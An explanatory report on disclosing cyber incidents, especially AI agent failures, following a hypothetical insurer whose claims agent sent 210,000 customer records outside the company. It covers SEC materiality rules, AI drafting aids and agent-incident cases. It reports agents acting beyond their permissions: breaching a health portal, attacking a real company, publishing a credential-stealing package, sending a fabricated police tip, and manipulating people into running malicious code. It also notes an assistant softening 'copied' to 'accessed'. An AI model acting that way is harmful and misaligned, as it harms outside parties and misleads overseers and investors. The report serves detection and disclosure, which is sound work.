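The SEC has not settled the matter. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) announced a wider review of Regulation S-K, the main rulebook for what companies tell investors, and asked for comments by 13 April 2026. The review covers Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage and oversee cyber risk. The associations want the SEC to rescind this item as well. To rescind Item 1.05, the SEC would also have to amend Form 8-K, which contains it.

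A&O Shearman's account of the SEC's disclosure proposals, published on 23 November, includes no proposal on Item 1.05. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Item 106 among the parts of Regulation S-K it would change. A further proposal may cover cybersecurity, according to Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*. The insurer's filing is still due on Tuesday.

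### What an assistant can do with the deadlines

An assistant can help most by matching the facts of the incident to the laws that may apply. It could read the team's notes, list where the affected customers live and what data the insurer lost, and ask about anything missing. It could then suggest which laws the lawyers should consider.

The assistant can leave the final answer to fixed rules. *ContextLens* (2026) describes a system in which a language model answers narrow questions about a case and the rules turn those answers into an overall judgement. For the EU AI Act, the researchers rebuilt an existing compliance checker as a map of questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a result with the relevant legal articles quoted.

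The insurer's lawyers could write similar rules for incident notices. The model would extract the time the team confirmed the leak, a lawyer would approve it, and ordinary calendar software would add 72 hours. That software should record the time zone, since 09:00 in New York is usually 14:00 in Dublin.

An assistant can also draft notices. *Accelerating Incident Response* (2026) presents a prototype that drafts the Italian data protection authority's breach form. The model first writes a report from the smaller evidence files, then adds details from a large recording of network traffic. The software matches each detail to a field on the official form and produces a document for a person to use, but does not submit it.

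Notices about agents may need information that ordinary breach forms don't cover. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts and recommend recording an agent's memory, its tools and how much it could do without approval. They also warn that reports can leak sensitive data and that attackers may target the systems that receive them. If an assistant collects the claims agent's records for a report, somebody should remove any customer details the regulator doesn't need.

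An assistant is also useful for checking that disclosures are consistent. By Thursday evening, the insurer may have sent two reports to the financial supervisor and one to the data protection authority, with a draft Form 8-K in progress. The assistant can flag that one document gives 12,000 affected customers and another 11,400, or that one attributes the incident to a thief while another leaves the cause open. Some differences will be correct because the facts changed between Monday and Thursday. The assistant should record the date and evidence for each figure so that people don't change an accurate update to match an old notice.

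### How an assistant can miss a deadline

An assistant can quote a real source and still give outdated information. The Mondaq article on CIRCIA and critical infrastructure gives September 2026 as CISA's target for the final rule, but CISA missed that target. An assistant that relied only on the original AI Act would give deadlines that the Omnibus has since postponed. Every entry in the assistant's list should include the date of the legal text it used and say whether that text is a proposal or law.

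Summaries by lawyers can contain mistakes too. The National Law Review article refers to 16 critical sectors but lists 17, apparently because it splits the sector for nuclear reactors, materials and waste into two. An assistant could repeat this error while citing the article accurately.

A missing jurisdiction is harder to notice, because nothing on the list looks wrong. Suppose a contractor in Bengaluru runs part of the claims database, and India's six-hour rule applies. If the insurer noticed the incident at 09:00 New York time, the report to CERT-In would be due at 15:00 the same day. If nobody told the assistant about the contractor, it might list only US and European duties. The team should give the assistant the locations of systems and suppliers as well as customers.

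The assistant may also invent a deadline or attach a real one to the wrong event. So many laws use 72 hours that a model might give that figure for a law with a different limit. It might also count GDPR's 72 hours from Wednesday's finding of materiality and set the deadline at 15:00 on Saturday, 54 hours too late. Counting the Form 8-K deadline from Monday's discovery would give Friday. Filing by then would not break the rule, but it could push the insurer into publishing before it was ready.

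### Tests of AI on regulatory questions

A tool built for lawyers is not necessarily safer than a general one. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin and Haszprunar, 2026) compared three off-the-shelf systems with five purpose-built assistants on 110 questions about the EU AI Act, and found that specialist development alone did not guarantee better performance. Experts had written a model answer, marking criteria and expected legal references for each question. Both researchers work for regenold, the regulatory consultancy that ran the test, but the firm published the code so that others can check it.

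A model's answers can also vary when it repeats the same task. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) reports a test in which five models drafted data protection documents under GDPR with different amounts of background information. The researchers scored how similar each model's drafts were from one run to the next, with higher scores for closer matches.

| Model | Consistency with the least information | Consistency with the most information |
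|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.49 | 0.78 |

Three of the models became much more consistent when given more background, but a small increase did not always help. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.49 to 0.43 with slightly more information, then rose with fuller background. This supports giving the insurer's assistant a complete fact sheet instead of a one-line request.

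On average, the drafts described compliance mechanisms less than half the time, although the document was required to include them. Some models also left out how long the company would keep the data or who was responsible for it. A model can omit the same legal requirement every time, so comparing two of its drafts is a poor way to check that nothing is missing.

Accuracy scores also need a baseline. *ContextLens* tested compliance judgements on 628 GDPR cases, of which 478 were violations. A program that called every case a violation would score 76%, so a vendor's tool with 80% accuracy on this set would be only about four percentage points better. None of the GDPR cases had "not applicable" as the right answer, so this part of the test can't show whether a tool recognises when GDPR does not apply. The AI Act part does test for this, with 211 "not applicable" cases out of 600.

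*AIReg-Bench* (2025) asked ten leading models to judge whether fictional high-risk AI systems complied with the AI Act, and compared their answers with legal experts' judgements. The models assessed technical documents that a language model had generated. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but an incident team usually works from scattered notes, with logs missing, rather than a finished description of the system.

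None of these studies was designed to test whether a tool could read about a live incident and list every required notice with its correct deadline. Small error rates would add up, as they do in incident investigations. A tool that handled each of ten duties correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A lawyer should check each deadline against the official text and then look for duties the assistant missed, starting with those in countries where suppliers run the insurer's systems.

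## Can AI judge whether an incident is material?

An assistant can give the insurer's disclosure committee most of the relevant facts before Wednesday's decision on whether the incident is material. The assistant is poorly suited to making that decision itself, because the legal test has no numerical threshold and past filings are a small, skewed sample of other companies' decisions.

### What a reasonable investor would want to know

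The test for materiality comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court case about what a company had left out of the papers it sent shareholders before a vote. The Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder, when choosing how to vote, would be substantially likely to treat it as important. It rejected a lower court's looser test, which covered any fact a shareholder might consider important and would make almost any hack material.

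A fact can be material without proof that it would have changed the shareholder's vote. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) quotes another formulation from the judgment, which asks whether the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. If the insurer has already announced that 210,000 records leaked, a corrected count of 212,000 would barely alter the mix, but news that the agent is still sending records would alter it significantly.

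Much of what investors care about after a hack, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers, has not happened yet. To decide whether an uncertain event is material, courts weigh its probability and likely size in light of the company's activity as a whole. They follow the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* (1988), which concerned merger talks that might have failed. The Court took this test from an earlier appeals court ruling, quoted in the Open Textbooks for Hong Kong extract.

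Suppose the insurer earns $80 million a year. Notifying customers will cost $1 million, and its lawyers estimate a 15% chance of $40 million in settlements and fines. The expected cost is 1 + 0.15 × 40, or $7 million, which is about 9% of a year's profit. The finance chief might call that tolerable. The general counsel might reply that investors would want to know about a 15% chance of losing half a year's profit. Their disagreement is about materiality, since they accept the same figures. If the insurer earned $800 million a year, the general counsel would have a much weaker case.

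An assistant can do this arithmetic, but the law sets no numerical threshold to compare the result with. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* notes that the judgment leaves open whether the threshold is $1 million, $10 million or some other amount. Jurors who know how events turned out may misjudge how likely they seemed beforehand, so the committee should record the 15% and the reasons for it on Wednesday, before anyone has sued.

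### Why a small loss can still be material

The SEC's disclosure rules require companies to consider qualitative factors as well as costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Caps 2024 with Another Cyber Enforcement Action*. These factors include the sensitivity of the information, damage to customers' trust and the possible effect of related incidents, according to an article on Mondaq. The SEC said in May 2024 that some incidents may be "so significant" that a company finds them material before working out their likely impact.

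Some of these factors are early signs of costs that nobody can estimate yet. For example, a customer can change a stolen password but not a date of birth, so a thief may be able to use the stolen records for years.

Other factors affect what investors think of the whole business. Suppose the insurer told investors in spring that AI agents would handle 80% of its claims by next year. If the claims agent sent out the records without anyone directing it to, investors would have reason to doubt that plan, even if this leak cost only $1 million.

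### The CB Financial filing

In May 2026, CB Financial Services had to decide whether an incident at its subsidiary Community Bank, a small bank in Pennsylvania, was material. According to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the bank learned on Tuesday 5 May that someone had handled customer information using an unauthorised AI application. The company called it an internal incident, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) presumes that an employee was trying to work more efficiently. The company decided on Thursday 7 May that the incident was material and filed the report on Monday 11 May, two business days before the deadline.

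The exposed information included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. The incident had not disrupted the bank's operations, its payment systems or customers' access to their accounts, and the company expected no material effect on its financial condition or results. It based its finding on the "volume and sensitive nature" of the information, but did not say how many customers were affected.

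In this filing, the company called an incident material but said it expected no material financial effect. The two statements are compatible because materiality depends on what an investor would want to know, while the forecast concerns the company's accounts. A bank's investors may care a great deal about how it handles customers' data. The trade associations that want to abolish Item 1.05 could still cite the filing as an example of the confusion they complain about.

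Associated Press' *CB Financial Services* (2026) reports net income of $4.3 million for the quarter in which the incident occurred, with revenue after interest costs in line with forecasts. These results are consistent with the company's expectation, although lawsuits usually take longer than a quarter. Even a $2 million settlement would equal almost half of that quarter's profit.

An assistant could have supplied some parts of this filing but not others.

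| Part of the filing | What an assistant could supply | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The bank became aware on 5 May | The times of the first alerts and messages | Which of them amounted to awareness |
| Names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth | A count of people and types of data in the affected files | Whether the team had found all the files |
| No disruption to operations | A check of outage records | Very little |
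| Material because of volume and sensitivity | Similar filings and the best arguments on each side | Whether a reasonable investor would consider the incident important |
| No expected material financial effect | An estimate of notification costs | How likely and how large any lawsuits would be, and whether to make a forecast at all |

An employee who pasted the affected files into another unapproved tool to count the Social Security numbers would repeat the incident. A company therefore needs an approved assistant with permission to read this kind of data before an incident occurs.

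### What a model could learn from past filings

The insurer might give its assistant earlier filings and ask how other companies decided similar cases. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the events in 292,984 Forms 8-K from January 2022 to June 2026. The model labelled 309 filings as reports of a cyber incident, and only 48 of those (16%) carried Item 1.05.

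The 16% is misleading because many of the 309 filings date from before December 2023, when Item 1.05 took effect. After that date, about a third of the filings labelled as cyber incidents used Item 1.05, and most of the others used the optional Item 8.01. These shares are approximate because a stronger model rated only 73% of the system's labels as correct across all event types.

Even with perfect labels, the item number would be a poor guide to materiality. A company that used Item 8.01 may have decided that its incident was immaterial, or may not have decided yet. A model trained to treat Item 1.05 as "material" and everything else as "immaterial" would partly learn companies' filing habits.

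Share prices seem to be a more objective measure of materiality. Block examined 54 filings under Item 1.05 up to November 2025 and found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after. Shares of companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while those of larger companies rose by 0.43%.

These figures are hard to use for several reasons. Block did not subtract movements in the wider market. He also grouped companies by their market value at the time he collected the data, so a company could have ended up in the small group because its shares collapsed after its filing. His 54 filings came from only 36 companies, and he treated each filing as a separate incident, though some may have been updates on the same attack.

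A fall in share price is also not the same as materiality. The price may rise after a serious incident if investors had expected worse. And the insurer's disclosure committee has to decide on Wednesday, before there is any price reaction to measure.

### AI incidents that companies never mentioned

For agent failures, the most relevant evidence comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents from public databases with the SEC filings of the companies that had built or used the systems. For each incident, the paper checks whether the company had mentioned that type of risk beforehand, and whether it mentioned the risk in its next regular report or reported the incident itself. Two language models labelled the data, and the main one agreed closely with human coders on samples of 100.

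Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before or after the incident. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents in which the company never disclosed the risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies that only used an AI system, as the insurer does, had disclosed the risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that only supplied one.

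Many of these omissions were probably lawful. Five large companies, including Alphabet and Amazon, account for 76% of the incidents, and a misleading AI-generated picture in search results would hardly matter to Alphabet's investors. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so neither they nor a model trained on the same records could tell which companies should have reported something.

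### Why precedents can mislead an assistant

Companies that decide an incident is immaterial usually don't publish that decision. Suppose that 200 listed companies each discover that an employee has put customers' Social Security numbers into an unapproved AI tool, and only the ten that find the incident material file a disclosure. A model given those filings would have no examples of the 190 immaterial incidents. The insurer's assistant would have the same problem. It might retrieve CB Financial's filing as the closest match and classify similar leaks as material. The Mondaq article cautions against reading the filing that way, because materiality depends on the facts of each case.

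Existing filings aren't independent of each other. Lawyers often start from an earlier document, so a phrase or conclusion can spread without much fresh thought. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies that had already disclosed the type of risk involved left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents. After another 44%, they made only edits that added nothing about that risk.

It is less clear whether companies also copy each other. In the same study, companies began to disclose more types of AI risk at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, rather than following whichever company had disclosed a risk first. This suggests a shared cause more than imitation, but in either case 50 similar filings are not 50 separate judgements.

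Past filings can still help if the assistant uses them to find facts and wording for people to compare. Dolphin and colleagues required their system to support every label with a quotation, and used software to check that the quotation appeared in the filing. When the model rated its confidence while labeling, it gave about three quarters of its labels the top score. A second pass, which reread only the quotation and the label's definition, gave the top score to 34%, and 96% of those were correct. The insurer's assistant could also quote each precedent, then check separately whether the quotation supports the comparison.

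### Fifty answers to the same question

An AI assistant may also give different answers to the same question. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran three OpenAI models 50 times each on finance and accounting tasks, using identical inputs. On a yes-or-no task, identifying forward-looking statements, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer in all 50 runs for more than 92% of sentences. Answers varied more when the models had to choose among several categories, and the less advanced models' forecasts of company earnings varied substantially.

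The models were often more consistent than human experts. Even on texts where the experts disagreed significantly about the tone, the models' own answers agreed 96.8–98.3% of the time. This consistency is useful for sorting thousands of news articles, but it could falsely reassure a disclosure committee. If the general counsel and the finance chief have good reasons to disagree, an assistant that answers "material" 50 times out of 50 doesn't resolve their disagreement, because it only applies the same unstated threshold each time.

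Taking the majority answer from three to five runs raised agreement from about 82% to 91% for GPT-4o-mini, but that removes only random variation.

All three models are old, so companies should not apply these percentages to current ones. They also can't assume that a newer model is more consistent, because GPT-3.5-turbo classified statements from the US central bank more consistently than the later GPT-4o-mini. The committee would learn more by changing a fact than by repeating the question. For example, it could ask again with 2,100 records instead of 210,000. If the assistant gives the same answer and the same reasons, it probably isn't taking the size of the leak into account.

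None of these studies tested if an AI model can judge whether an incident is material. A vendor that cites them as proof that its tool can make that decision is overstating their results.

### How "may" became misleading at Flagstar

Once the committee has made its finding, a language model can produce a polished draft of the filing within a minute. A case against Flagstar, an American bank, shows how much can depend on one word of a filing. In late 2021, attackers encrypted about 30% of the bank's workstations and servers, according to Morrison Foerster. They also took the personal information of about 1.5 million people, on 3 and 4 December according to NYU's Securities Enforcement Empirical Database.

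Three months later, Flagstar published its annual report. In its summary of the settlement order, the SEC (2024) contrasts the bank's statements with what had already happened.

| Date in 2022 | What Flagstar told the public | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, annual report | Attacks "may interrupt our business or compromise the sensitive data of our customers" | An attack had interrupted its business, and attackers had taken customer data |
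| 17 June, website notice | There had been unauthorised "access" to its network and customer data | Attackers had copied the data out of the network and disrupted several systems |
| 9 August, quarterly report | Again, there had been unauthorised "access" | The same |

The March sentence was true as a statement about the future, but a reader would take it to mean that no serious attack had happened yet. Morrison Foerster explains that the wording mirrored the bank's report for 2020. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the bank had suffered another breach earlier in 2021, through a file-transfer product, so two breaches had made that wording out of date. The August report also described the later attack as recent, more than seven months after it ended.

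Flagstar paid a $3.55 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. The law on such wording is unsettled. A court had earlier dismissed the SEC's claims about risk disclosures against the software company SolarWinds, and the Supreme Court declined to rule on a similar question in a case involving Facebook. A company can avoid the problem with one plain sentence about the attack, so it gains little by relying on that uncertainty.

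The SEC also criticised how information reached the people who decided on disclosure. According to Morrison Foerster, these decision-makers received regular updates on the attack, but the bank's policies gave too little guidance on which factors mattered for materiality. An assistant could help by keeping a list of those factors and showing which ones the latest update left out.

Accurate reassurance can also mislead. Newsday's *Hicksville-based Flagstar bank to pay $3.6M fine for misleading customers, investors* reports that a firm hired by the bank found no evidence of customer data posted on the dark web, and that the breach affected about a quarter of the bank's customers. A notice that gave only the first fact would be true but would lead customers to badly underestimate the breach.

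### Catching such a sentence, or writing one

An assistant could easily write Flagstar's March sentence. If the insurer asks it to update last year's risk section without giving it the incident notes, it will probably keep "may". Even with the notes, it may imitate the filings it was trained on, most of which describe harm as a possibility. If a manager asks for a calmer draft, it could also replace "copied" with "accessed".

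Copying CB Financial's forecast of no material financial effect carries a similar danger. The company made the forecast while still investigating the scope and cause of its incident, and its managers may have had good grounds for it. But an assistant could add the same sentence to the insurer's filing because similar filings contain it, even if nobody at the insurer had estimated the cost. The finance chief should be able to show the estimate behind any such statement.

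To catch these errors, the insurer could have a second assistant compare every sentence of the draft with the dated list of facts behind its regulatory notices. It would flag "may" or "could" wherever the event has already happened, weak verbs such as "accessed" for data that left the company, and any reassurance without a supporting fact. It should also check the notices on the insurer's website, since the SEC's findings against Flagstar covered a website notice.

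This check has to use the whole draft and the full list of facts. Dolphin and colleagues warn that their second pass, which checks only a quotation, can't catch a sentence that looks correct on its own but conflicts with the rest of the filing. Flagstar's sentence would have passed a quotation-only check.

Some alarms will be false because an annual report properly contains many sentences with "may", but a lawyer can dismiss those quickly. A missing fact is more dangerous. If the security team has not recorded that the data left the network, neither assistant will detect that "access" understates what happened, so someone from that team should read the final draft. The lawyers should decide beforehand where to keep earlier drafts, since opponents may later ask a court for them.

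On Wednesday afternoon, the first draft from the insurer's assistant might read:

> Our AI systems may malfunction, which could result in unauthorised access to customer data. We do not expect this incident to have a material financial impact.

After checking it against the facts, the disclosure committee could replace it with:

> Last weekend, an AI agent that we use to handle claims sent about 210,000 customer records to an address outside the company. We have found no sign that an intruder caused the transfer, but we do not yet know why the agent sent the records. We consider the incident material because of the number of customers affected and the sensitivity of their data. We cannot yet estimate the cost of legal claims or regulatory action.

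## What have companies disclosed about agent failures, and how fast?

The insurer will tell investors about the leak in its Form 8-K, but other businesses may need to know sooner so they can act. If the missing claims records include the bank details of 300 repair firms, those firms can't watch for fraud until they know about the leak. In several of the agent failures that became public in 2026, the affected organisations waited months to hear.

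### Four dates in each case

Four dates matter in each case: when the agent acted, when its operator detected the action, when the operator told those affected, and when it published an account. All five cases below happened while AI developers or researchers were training or testing agents, so they are only a rough guide to how an ordinary company would detect and disclose a failure.

| Case in 2026 | Action | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
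|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | Unclear |
| Anthropic models in security tests | From April | After 21 July | Within days of starting a review | 30 July |
| False police tip from an Anthropic model | 18 July | About 28 September | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | About September |
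| UK AI Security Institute's agents on GitHub | Unclear | Unclear | Before publication | 4 August |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the breach of the country's public health insurance portal. This figure and the delays in the police and Google cases come from the TechRadar opinion piece by the Mitiga co-founder. A committee should check all three against the companies' own statements before relying on them.

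Anthropic, which develops Claude, began looking for incidents after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to an article on Mondaq, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that had affected outside organisations. The instructions had described the test environment as simulated and offline, but a configuration error had left the machines connected.

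The six runs made up three incidents. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with a fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Another published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. The third broke into an outside application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic later reported that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days.

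The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on 122 runs. The institute had switched off the model providers' cyber safeguards and given its agents internet access to measure what they could do, so the agents had not escaped. A second Mondaq article, which compares the summer's disclosures, describes how one agent created fake accounts to simulate support for its work and messaged real people to get them to run malicious code. The institute told GitHub, the code-sharing site involved, before publishing the report. GitHub suspended the agent's account and helped notify the affected users.

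### A ledger of 59 incidents

Manifold Security has compiled a longer list of public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the list had 59 entries on 30 October, covering July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. By comparison, a bill in the US Senate would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

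The disclosures were also incomplete. Only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% (about seven) with the exact model and version. The insurer needs the version to tell whether its claims agent runs on the model that failed elsewhere, and it needs the cause to decide whether to change the agent's permissions, its software or its exposure to strangers' documents.

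Manifold sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if disclosure looks slow and patchy. The larger problem is that the ledger contains only public cases. If companies kept just 60 similar incidents secret, most incidents would never have become public, and a 70-day median would describe only the minority that did.

The cut-off date, by contrast, lowers the median. An incident that began on 1 September could be in the ledger by 30 October only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. Incidents from the same month that companies disclose more slowly will appear later, so the median for recent incidents will probably rise. The ledger is better evidence that disclosures leave out basic facts than that companies normally take 70 days to disclose.

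### Slow to notice or slow to tell?

The 70 days combine two delays with different remedies. A company that is slow to notice a failure needs better monitoring and somebody to read the results, while one that notices quickly but says nothing for a month needs a person with the authority to decide to disclose it.

Most of Anthropic's delay was in detecting the incidents. The earliest dated from April, and the review began after 21 July, so at least 82 days passed before anyone knew. Anthropic disclosed the incidents at most nine days after the review began. An alert on connections to outside addresses might have saved almost three months, whereas faster legal review could have saved only a few days.

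TechRadar doesn't say when OpenAI detected the Medicare breach, so the 84 days could reflect slow detection or slow disclosure. OpenAI may have discovered the breach in early September and told Australia promptly, or it may have known in July and delayed telling Australia. Google's four months are ambiguous for a similar reason, since a company can take that long to establish what its agent did or to admit it.

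The incidents are hard to notice partly because they are rare, occurring in six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample would have to cover about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. Spot checks therefore can't replace a search of every run. An assistant is well suited to that search, provided somebody has told it what to look for.

The police tip shows that such a search can be too narrow. The model sent the tip on 18 July, before Anthropic's review began, but Anthropic did not detect it until two months after publishing the results. The tip may have come from a run outside the reviewed set, or the search may have been designed to find break-ins and missed a message. An assistant searching the claims agent's sessions should look for any contact with an outsider that the task did not require, including emails.

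The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA suggests a way to detect some incidents sooner. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists "canaries" among the guidance's detection methods. As a canary, the insurer could plant a fictitious customer record that no genuine claim would use, and raise an alarm whenever an agent opened it. The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report problems, since a repair firm may notice a strange file before the insurer does.

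Many companies would struggle to detect an AI security breach. HiddenLayer (2026), another seller of AI security, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered one in the previous 12 months.

Whichever delay is to blame, the affected company loses evidence. TechRadar notes that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. An organisation that learns of a breach on day 84 has six days to save its records from the day it happened, and one that learns after four months has probably lost them. In its first message, the insurer should tell its repair firms to preserve their logs, even if it can tell them little else.

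### Early notice or firm facts?

Early notice matters because the recipient can limit the damage. In the Anthropic incident involving the software package, one of the 15 systems belonged to a security company. The package sent out that company's credentials, and the model used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure. Just a warning to replace the credentials would have been useful long before anyone could explain the model's reasoning.

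Early notice also protects trust, provided it avoids premature assurances. *Keeping Communications Credible After a Cyber Attack* (Fogg and MacMichael, 2026) advises companies to state what they know, consider outlining what they don't, and explain how they are finding out. It warns that premature assurances bring short-term relief but damage credibility if the investigation later contradicts them.

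Companies also have good reasons to wait. The National Law Review's *Cyber Incident Response* draws on a law firm's experience of thousands of breaches and cautions that a notice with few facts and no clear timeline can be counterproductive. A repair firm told only of "an incident affecting some partners" may cut off the insurer's access and delay repairs, or do nothing. Publishing early can also help attackers, which is the banking associations' main objection to Item 1.05. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was far too long, but that the right delay depended on the type of incident and the time needed to fix the vulnerabilities.

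A rough calculation can help with the first objection. Suppose each repair firm would spend $500 checking its accounts after a warning, and the insurer needs three more days to be certain which firms are in the file. If a firm's bank details did leak, each day without a warning would cost it $2,000 on average, or $6,000 over the three days. Warning a firm now is worthwhile if the chance that its details leaked is above 500 / 6,000, or about 8%. These figures are invented, so the exact threshold matters less than the fact that it is far below certainty. Frequent false alarms would raise the threshold, because firms would stop paying attention to warnings.

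The objection about publicity applies much less to a private message. Jack Nelson, security chief and deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that companies may often need to contact their users before going public. The UK institute contacted GitHub first. The insurer could warn the repair firms on Tuesday and publish a fuller account once it understands the cause, if any legal deadline for publication allows. But a message to 300 firms may well leak, so the insurer should have a short public statement ready.

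Fear of punishment is harder to deal with. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of respondents admitted withholding reports of a breach for fear of a backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. The percentages don't show how serious those breaches were or who wasn't told about them, but they suggest that a duty to report won't be enough if the first company to report a breach takes all the blame.

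Pustozerova and colleagues point to aviation as a field that both requires reporting and protects those who report. EU aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and does not punish people for reporting. They contrast this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing commercial secrets have contributed to under-reporting.

The insurer can use part of aviation's approach internally by promising not to discipline people for prompt, honest reports. The risk committee can ask for that promise in advance. An engineer who realises on Monday that he gave the claims agent too much access would then be more likely to say so, which could save the team a day. Aviation's approach would not protect the insurer from customers' lawsuits, and it probably shouldn't.

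### What a useful notice contains

The October guidance has three practices for reporting to affected parties, government and the public. Operators should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. They should make any legally required reports to government, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and NSA. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, such as the second bulk export that the insurer's software blocked on Sunday. Where appropriate, operators should also inform the public "as early as feasible", in The Vanguard USA's words.

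The agencies want operators' voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. Conventional breach notices often omit this. An insurer could accurately report that "an unauthorised transfer of data occurred", but another company would not learn from this that its own claims agent might do the same.

Pustozerova and colleagues give a more detailed list of what to record. The 23 experts behind the list appear to be the paper's other co-authors, and the paper does not test it on a real incident. The researchers designed the list for agents compromised by an attacker, but they say the description of the agent could also be used for other failures. Their most useful idea is to record both what the agent could do and what it did. For example, the claims agent may have had permission to use twelve tools and used two on Saturday.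 The two it used help explain what happened, while the full set shows what else to check.

Combining their list with the agencies' practices, a notice to an affected company could include the following.

| Part of the notice | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| Times of the agent's first and last actions, with the time zone | Search and preserve the right logs |
| Accounts and addresses the agent used | Revoke access and look for other activity |
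| What it read, changed, sent or left behind | Remove leftovers and work out its own legal duties |
| Tools and permissions it had, and those it used | Judge what else it could have reached |
| Model, version and surrounding software | Check its own agents for the same weakness |
| Who or what gave the agent its task | Tell planted instructions from uninstructed action |
| Confirmed facts, inferences and open questions, with the time of the next update | Decide what to do now and what can wait |

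The row on accounts matters because the operator can't revoke everything itself. TechRadar notes that, under the guidance, developers should revoke the credentials they control, which leaves the affected company to cancel any access it granted. The notice should identify each credential without printing it in full, because anyone who intercepted the message could use a complete one.

A company should also record far more than it sends. Investigators may need the agent's complete message history, but a repair firm needs only the parts that concern it. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements of a report should be required and which optional, and they worry that too long a list would create an administrative burden. On Tuesday, the insurer could mark the model and cause as "not yet known" and still send a useful notice.

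### How an assistant could assemble the notices

An assistant would start with the claims agent's logs and other systems' records of its activity. It would list every outside address, account and company in them, with the time and the relevant log line. It would also list the businesses whose details were in the stolen file, and so find the 300 repair firms.

Next, the assistant would match each entry to a contact, which depends on records the company has prepared in advance. Mondaq's *Managing The Long Tail Of A Data Breach* recommends a current data map that shows where each type of record is kept, who owns it and how long the company keeps it. With this map and a register of suppliers, the assistant could find the right person at each repair firm and the contract clause that sets a deadline. Many contracts between businesses require notice within 24 to 72 hours, according to *Cyber Incident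 Response*. Without the map, the assistant would have to guess from names in a spreadsheet.

One of Anthropic's models attacked the wrong company because the company had the same name as a fictional target. An assistant that guesses from names could make a similar mistake and send one firm's bank details to another, causing a new data breach. The assistant should match firms by supplier number or web domain, and a person should check every match before anything is sent.

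The logs will also omit people whom the agent affected indirectly. The model that published the harmful package had no contact with the 15 systems that ran it and had no information about them. Finding the people affected requires records held by somebody else, such as the site that distributed the package. In the UK case, GitHub was able to help notify affected users. In the insurer's case, the storage company that hosts the unrecognised address may know who owns the account and whether anyone has downloaded the file, so the insurer should contact it first.

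The assistant could then draft a notice for each recipient that contains only that firm's information and labels each statement as confirmed, inferred or unknown. When the facts change, it can list who received the earlier version and needs a correction. This work is tedious with 300 recipients, and tired people are likely to make mistakes.

The insurer can test before an incident whether its records would support such a notice. The Mondaq article on the summer's disclosures suggests choosing one important task that an agent performs and trying to reconstruct it from records alone, including the agent's instructions, the model, the credentials it used and the outsiders it contacted. It also suggests checking which of those records would still exist 90 days later. The insurer can try this on a routine claim, because if an assistant and an analyst can't answer these questions then, they won't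 be able to after a leak.

On Tuesday afternoon, the notice to one repair firm might read:

> On Saturday night, an AI agent we use to handle claims sent a file of claims records to an address outside our company. We have confirmed that the file contains your firm's bank details. We do not yet know why the agent sent it or whether anyone has opened it. Please check any request to change payment details by phone, and keep your email and login records from Saturday onwards. The agent also had access to your booking system. We have found no sign that it used this access on Saturday, but we have not finished checking. Please cancel the access key you issued to us in March. We will update you by six on Thursday evening.

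The insurer should also phone the firms, using numbers it already has on file, because an unexpected email about bank details and access keys looks like phishing.

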